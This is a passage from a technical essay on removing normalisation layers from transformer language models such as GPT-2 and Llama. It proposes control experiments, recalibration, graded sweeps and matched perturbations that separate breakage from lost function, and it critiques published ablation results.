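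The role of the confidence neurons in GPT-2 XL is also unclear. The preprint describes XL as an exception because ablating its top three confidence neurons made the original model more confident instead of less. But ablation also made the original GPT-2 Medium more confident, which conflicts with describing XL as an exception.

### The first token

In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows to nearly ten times the length of the others, but in the LN-free model it doesn't. The first token's vector is still long in the fine-tuned control, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the change.

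Other researchers had identified this long vector as a key mechanism behind attention sinks. In the LN-free model the vector is roughly a tenth as long as in the original, but Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, though the confidence intervals don't overlap.

In the original model, attention receives only the direction of the first token's vector, not its length, which may explain why so many sinks survive. A long vector helps keep that direction stable. If a later sublayer adds a vector of length 200 at right angles, a vector of length 3,600 turns by about 3 degrees, while one of length 400 turns by 27 degrees. The LN-free model has to maintain the sink without this stability, but its heads can still detect the first token by its direction.

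On this account, normalisation made the long first-token vector possible. The original weights could use length to fix a direction because the next layer always removed the length. Without per-token division, the same vector would produce keys and values nearly ten times too large, so fine-tuning had to shorten it.

The penalty on uneven standard deviations complicates this conclusion, because it might have shortened the first token's vector even with every LayerNorm intact. Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without the penalty but give no measurements from those runs. The evidence for attention is weaker still, because they report the share of heads only for the original and LN-free models. The fall of ten percentage points could therefore also come from fine-tuning or the penalty.

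### Anchoring the scale during training

The final normalisation layer also prevents training from reducing the loss simply by lengthening the final vector. Kanavalau and colleagues call this function scale anchoring, and it operates only while the weights are changing.

With the layer in place, the length of the final vector $x$ doesn't affect the loss $\ell$, so the slope of the loss along $x$ is zero (ignoring $\varepsilon$):

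$$x\cdot\nabla_x\,\ell = 0.$$

This holds for any differentiable loss.

If a fixed linear map replaces the layer, the logits $z$ grow in proportion to the vector. For cross-entropy loss with correct token $y$, the slope becomes

$$x\cdot\nabla_x\,\ell = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that this is negative whenever the correct token already has the highest logit, so gradient descent lengthens the vector.

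When another token is correct, the slope can be positive. For logits of 3, 2 and 0, it is −0.36 if the first token is correct, 0.64 if the second is and 2.64 if the third is. If the model's probabilities are accurate, these slopes average to zero. So on text that remains partly unpredictable, the push towards larger logits should stop once the model's confidence matches its accuracy, though it can last a long time while the predictions are still improving.

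The penalty that Kanavalau and colleagues used to keep the logits from growing is $\lambda(r - r_0)^2$, where $r$ is the final vector's root mean square, $r_0$ is a fixed target and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Its gradient is

$$\frac{2\lambda\,(r - r_0)}{d\,r}\,x,$$

which points along the vector itself. Gradient descent therefore shortens a vector that is too long and lengthens one that is too short. In the TinyStories runs, the penalty also brought the size of the gradients inside the blocks close to that of models that had kept the final layer.

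The penalty that Baroni and colleagues used takes the current average over the batch as its target, so it doesn't anchor the scale the way a fixed target does, as Kanavalau and colleagues point out. If every token's standard deviation rose from 10 to 20, the target would rise too and the penalty would stay at zero. With a fixed target of 10, the penalty would rise to $100\lambda$.

This difference suggests another possible cause of the overconfidence in GPT-2 Medium. Baroni and colleagues replaced its final normalisation layer at step 188 and trained until step 500, so nothing fixed the overall size of the logits for more than 300 steps. The logits could have grown during that time, which would lower the entropy whether or not the confidence neurons worked. Comparing the calibration of models trained with the two penalties would help test this explanation.

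Scale anchoring isn't needed at inference, because the weights no longer change. The fully norm-free TinyStories models use neither the final normalisation layer nor the penalty once training ends. But confidence neurons still need that normalisation layer at inference, because they can lower the model's confidence only if it computes a new scale for each token.

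## Control experiments that separate the two kinds of damage

A single before-and-after comparison can't show how much of a rise in loss is breakage and how much is functional effect. Several runs that each change one thing can narrow the possibilities, and five conditions are a sensible minimum. The losses in the table are invented, but those for the intact model and the two retrained models are close to what Baroni and colleagues measured for GPT-2 Small.

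| Condition | What the researcher changes | Loss (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Nothing | 3.10 |
| Identity replacement | Deletes the normalisation layers | 9.00 |
| Fixed scale | Makes each layer divide by a constant | 3.60 |
| Fixed scale, retrained | Fixes the scales, then trains the model further | 3.08 |
| Intact, retrained | Gives the original model the same further training | 3.01 |

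The researcher folds the mean subtraction, gain and bias into neighbouring weights beforehand, so that identity replacement is the same as dividing by one.

Deleting the layers raises the loss by 5.90, but holding their scale constant raises it by only 0.50. Neither model divides per token, and they differ only in the constants they divide by, so the missing per-token division can't explain the 5.40 difference. The fixed scale avoids that much of the damage, and a better constant might avoid more.

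The remaining 0.50 combines the effect of losing the adjustment with the mismatch that remains even with a good constant. Retraining then lowers the loss to 3.08, slightly below the original 3.10. This would look like an improvement without the retrained control, which reaches 3.01. The model without per-token division is therefore 0.07 worse than the control.

Interpreting a gap of 0.07 also requires repeated training runs, because one retrained model and one control can't show how much the loss varies between runs, however long they train. Kanavalau and colleagues trained each of their small TinyStories models six times. For the largest, removing all but the final normalisation layer raised the average loss by 0.0091, about five times the standard deviation between runs, which was at most 0.0018.

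### Why the differences are not shares of the cause

The 5.90 does not necessarily divide into 5.40 of breakage, 0.43 of further breakage that retraining repaired, and 0.07 of functional effect, even though the numbers add up. The 0.07 comes from comparing two sets of retrained weights, while the 0.50 comes from comparing two uses of the original weights. The 0.43 difference could include a function that the original model needed and the retrained model learned to perform in another way.

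Even without retraining, two causes of damage can overlap. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 when its inputs have the right scale and a per-token adjustment works, but only 0.1 if either condition fails. The loss is then 0.22 in the intact model and 2.30 with one fault or both. Each fault alone adds 2.08, but when both are present, repairing just one recovers nothing. Repairing the other then recovers the full 2.08, so the order of the repairs determines which fault appears to have caused all the damage.

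Ablation effects in real networks can be just as far from additive. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports the effect of zeroing every subset of a group of four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Zeroing one neuron raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, zeroing three raised it to at most 24.9, and zeroing all four raised it to 1.59 million. In terms of loss, the four separate increases add up to 0.09, but the joint increase is 11.4, which can't sensibly be divided among the neurons.

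The five conditions are better at setting limits on the functional effect. If fixing the scale raises the loss by 0.50, the original weights probably don't depend on per-token adjustment for much more than that, unless the change in vector length helps the model in some other way. The 9.00 increase from deletion sets no useful limit.

### Re-estimating stored statistics

Some of the 0.50 may come from constants that were right for the intact model but are wrong for the altered one. Research on batch normalisation suggests a check, because those layers also divide by stored statistics at inference. If the statistics no longer fit the network, a researcher can remeasure them without changing any weights. If performance then recovers by a large amount, the weights were still good and the stored statistics caused the damage.

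*REPAIR* (2022) applied this idea to merged networks. Averaging the weights of two trained networks, after reordering the neurons of one to match the other, makes activations vary less than in either original. For example, if two matching neurons each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4, their average has a variance of 0.7. Later layers then receive a weaker signal than they were trained on. Rescaling the inputs to each neuron's non-linear function repairs much of the damage, and in ResNet18, a standard image network, it cut the extra error caused by merging from 16% to 1.5%.

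The method in *REPAIR* grew out of a 2018 procedure by Izmailov and colleagues, who reset batch normalisation statistics after averaging networks. It also works on networks with LayerNorm or no normalisation. Merging networks with LayerNorm already produced relatively low error, perhaps because LayerNorm recomputes its scale and so corrects part of the change by itself.

*Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) studies small networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. The main detector sorts traffic into 34 types and has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters along a list of traffic features. Biswas pruned it by setting the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer to zero, then fine-tuned it. The first layer had only 192 weights, so 38 remained. Macro-F1 (a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the 34 types) fell from 0.542 to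 0.271 across five separately trained detectors.

Biswas then passed 200 batches of unlabelled training records through the pruned detectors and recomputed the batch normalisation statistics. This changed no weights but raised macro-F1 to 0.502, recovering 85% of the lost performance. The worst detector improved from 0.009 to 0.519. Four variants of the convolutional detector with starved first layers recovered 83% to 92% of their loss, so the main problem was miscalibration rather than missing weights.

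In further runs, updating only the stored means recovered the whole gain, while updating only the variances recovered 0.5% of it. The first of the two normalisation layers accounted for 98% of the gain. Most of its means were almost exactly right, but a few were off by up to 0.77 standard deviations. Recalibration changed performance by only 0.001 in detectors pruned in one step without starving the first layer, so it wasn't just improving every network.

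Recalibration didn't repair all the damage. Biswas recovered between 44% and 65% of the lost performance in networks without convolutions and 38% in a convolutional detector trained on a second dataset, where pruning must also have removed something that correct statistics couldn't restore. Recalibrating the main detector helped only after fine-tuning, when it added 0.231 to macro-F1. Before fine-tuning, it changed macro-F1 from 0.008 to 0.006. The study is a single-author preprint, and it doesn't establish why fine-tuning left the means at the wrong values.

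LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute a new scale for every token, so an intact transformer has no stored scale to recalibrate. Replacing them with a fixed scale introduces one. To recalibrate, a researcher can fix the scale in the first layer, measure the average scale at the second layer of the altered model, fix that one, and continue to the last layer. If this lowered the loss in the invented example from 3.60 to 3.20, then badly calibrated constants caused 0.40 of the 0.50 increase. Running this check before any retraining leaves the original weights unchanged.

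### Moving gradually from a measured scale to a constant

Testing only the intact and fixed-scale models doesn't show how the damage builds up between them. A graded version multiplies the vector of token $i$ by

$$m_i(g) = \frac{g}{\sigma_i} + \frac{1-g}{\bar\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the token's own scale statistic and $\bar\sigma$ is the constant. The layer normalises fully at $g = 1$ and uses a fixed scale at $g = 0$. The researcher leaves the weights unchanged and measures the loss at several values of $g$.

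Kanavalau and colleagues use the same kind of blend in their gate, but they lower the gate value while the weights are still training and evaluate the finished models with it at zero. Their results therefore don't show how a frozen model responds at intermediate values.

A steady rise in loss would suggest that the fixed-scale result is representative, while a sudden jump would suggest that the network had entered a different state, for example because attention had saturated or the residual stream had begun to grow out of control. After such a jump, the loss at $g = 0$ would mostly measure how badly the network had collapsed. A jump shows the researcher where to look for breakage but doesn't prove it, since a function can also stop working abruptly.

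A second sweep can lower the constant from $\bar\sigma$ to 1, going from the fixed-scale model to the deleted one. None of the models in this sweep has per-token division, so the curve shows only how the weights respond to inputs of the wrong overall size. It also shows whether the 5.40 accumulates steadily or appears mostly at one step.

Published sweeps of other components include both gradual responses and thresholds. Biswas moved the stored batch normalisation statistics in a straight line from their wrong values to the recalibrated ones. The first 30% of the path gave 41% of the recovery and the last 30% gave 17%, so the response was fairly even, although Biswas had predicted a threshold. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* found a very sharp threshold when shrinking the activations of seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Perplexity was 6.09 at half their normal size but 2,194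 at three tenths, so an experiment that tested only half size would have missed the jump.

### Perturbations matched in size

Any large enough disturbance can harm a network, so a researcher also needs to know whether a different disturbance of the same size would do as much damage.

Gong and colleagues used a control of this kind in their search for backup attention heads. When they removed GPT-2 Small's three main name-copying heads, they could identify the known backups with an AUC of about 0.94. Removing any three important heads might have worked as well, so they drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the real set in harm to the task, total change in the model's output, and depth in the network. Removing these sets instead gave an AUC of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.13, which is no better than guessing. The original result therefore depended on which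 heads they removed, not merely on how much they disrupted the model.

A similar control for normalisation could keep the sizes of the errors but assign them to different tokens. Suppose three tokens have standard deviations of 4, 5 and 6. Dividing all three by 5 makes their vectors 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the normal length. In the control run, the researcher leaves normalisation working but multiplies its outputs by 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. The next weights receive the same length errors, but the errors no longer depend on each token's own standard deviation.

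Shuffling the errors preserves more of the layer's function than fixing the scale does. If a confidence neuron raises the scale statistic, an intact final layer still shrinks the logits for that token, with some noise from the added multiplier. A fixed scale removes this effect. If the shuffled errors do nearly as much damage as the fixed scale, unfamiliar vector lengths probably cause most of the damage. If they do much less, the damage depends on which tokens receive which errors, as it would if the model used the layer's per-token scaling.

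The researcher should shuffle the multipliers between tokens the same way in every layer, because a token with a long vector in one layer usually has a long vector in the next. The first token should keep its own multiplier, because moving its extreme value to an ordinary token would create an error that the fixed-scale model never makes.

### First tokens and ordinary tokens

Another reason to treat the first token separately is that many heads attend to it, so an error in its vector can raise the loss throughout the text. Comparing the loss at the first position with the loss elsewhere won't reveal this, because most of the damage appears at other positions.

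The better comparison fixes the scale only for the first token in one run and only for the remaining tokens in another. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first run raises the loss by 0.40, the second by 0.08, and fixing the scale for all tokens by 0.50. Most of the damage would then come from one unusual token, and a separate constant for that token might remove it. These results would provide little evidence about whether the model needs to adjust the scale of ordinary tokens.

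Researchers should also report the median loss and the losses on the worst texts, because a few texts can dominate the average. Three samples raised the LN-free GPT-2 XL's average loss on The Pile to 130. Kanavalau and colleagues list robustness to unusually large activations as an open question for their gated models. For GPT-2, they report only one average per model and dataset, with no separate measurement for the first token.

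### Predictions made before the run

Breakage tends to harm many abilities together, so a functional explanation is more convincing if researchers predict before the experiment which behaviours will change and which will not.

Holding the final normalisation layer's scale constant should cancel the effect of the confidence neurons, but not that of the neurons that adjust predictions towards overall token frequencies. If both groups lose their effects, the intervention has done more than remove the divisor's dependence on the token.

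Another check is to measure how much an ablation changes the model's predictions on text unrelated to the task. Gong and colleagues did this when comparing ways of choosing eight backup heads for a name-copying task. They removed each set of eight along with the three main heads and measured the change in predictions on unrelated text as a KL divergence. It was 0.09 for the known backups, 0.14 for heads chosen by their own method, 0.24 for random heads, and 0.47 for heads chosen only for their large effects after the first removal. The last group included heads that mattered to the model generally, so a fall in task performance alone would have been weak evidence that they were backups.

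Writing down the criteria beforehand makes it harder to reinterpret a failed prediction as a success. Biswas did this for every experiment and published the outcomes. Of 82 entries, 38 met their criteria, 34 didn't, and 10 were reference values with no pass mark. By Biswas's account, each failure narrowed a claim without changing the proposed mechanism. One of these failures was the even response to the displaced statistics.

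### Removing normalisation from a model that has already collapsed

One published experiment shows how much a missing control can matter. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that zeroing four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct raised perplexity to 1.59 million, and tries to rule out numerical and normalisation problems. The test gave almost identical results in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which is good evidence against rounding errors or overflow.

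They then kept the four neurons at zero and removed LayerNorm at one position at a time. (Llama models actually use RMSNorm.) Perplexity remained between about 67,000 and 3.8 million at all 16 positions. The paper concludes that the collapse comes from losing semantic information, not from unstable normalisation. The experiments it reports on this model leave most of the relevant comparisons empty:

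| | Normalisation working | One layer removed | Scale fixed or frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neurons active | 17.9 | No result | No result |
| Four neurons at zero | 1.59 million | 67,000 to 3.8 million | No result |
| Four neurons at another value | No result | No result | No result |

The most important missing control is a run that removes a layer but leaves the neurons active. If perplexity stayed near 20 in that run, the model could work without the layer, so the collapse that persisted after removal in the masked model would be due to zeroing the neurons. If perplexity rose to 500,000, removing the layer would be enough to break the model, so removal could not have rescued the masked model, whatever caused the original collapse.

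The figures also contain too little information to compare one collapse with another. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so guessing evenly would give a perplexity of 128,256. Above that level, perplexity mainly reflects how confidently the model chooses wrong tokens. Removing the layer lowered perplexity below 1.59 million in 12 of the 16 positions, by a factor of 24 in the best case, but only one of the 16 results was better than even guessing.

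Removing one layer also leaves most of the possible normalisation problem in place. If zeroing the neurons changes the length of the residual stream, the later layers that remain can still rescale it. The model has 33 normalisation layers, two in each of its 16 blocks and one at the end. The paper doesn't specify how it removed a layer or whether a position means one layer of a block or both, but at least 31 layers remained in every run.

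The ablation damage also depends on the replacement value. The paper also tested values other than zero in two 70-billion-parameter models with normalisation working. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, zeroing the critical neurons raised perplexity from 5.54 to 3.85 million, but reversing the sign of their activations raised it only to 25.8. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, perplexity reached about 21,900 with zeroing and 126 with sign reversal. Zeroing did far more damage in both models, even though zero is closer to the normal activation than the sign-reversed value is.

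Normalisation could produce this pattern. Suppose a neuron adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to a stream of length 10. The total length is 31.6, and it stays 31.6 if the neuron's output changes sign. Zeroing the output reduces the length to 10, so the next normalisation layer makes everything else 3.2 times as large. But reversed activations also keep information that zeroing destroys, so the comparison doesn't settle the cause. The length would also change gradually as the activations shrink, which doesn't readily explain the sudden collapse as they go from half to three tenths of their normal size.

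Another check in the paper probably doesn't rule out rescaling, although it appears to. The paper reports that the average change in "RMSNorm values" after zeroing the neurons was zero in three models at all three precisions. It defines the change as the value after masking minus the value before, but doesn't specify which value. If it were the scale statistic, an average change of exactly zero would be remarkable in a model whose activations had changed enough to destroy its predictions. A layer's learned gain would give zero automatically, because masking doesn't alter the weights. The root mean square of the layer's output before the gain would also give zero, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, because the layer sets it to one.

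A more direct test would freeze every scale at its value in the unmasked model while holding the four neurons at zero. If perplexity returned close to 17.9, changes in scale would be necessary for the collapse. If the model still collapsed, that would favour the paper's explanation but wouldn't prove it, since freezing the scales can itself send vectors of the wrong length to later weights. Setting the neurons to their average activations instead of zero would help separate these possibilities, because the stream might then keep nearly its normal length without any change to the normalisation layers.
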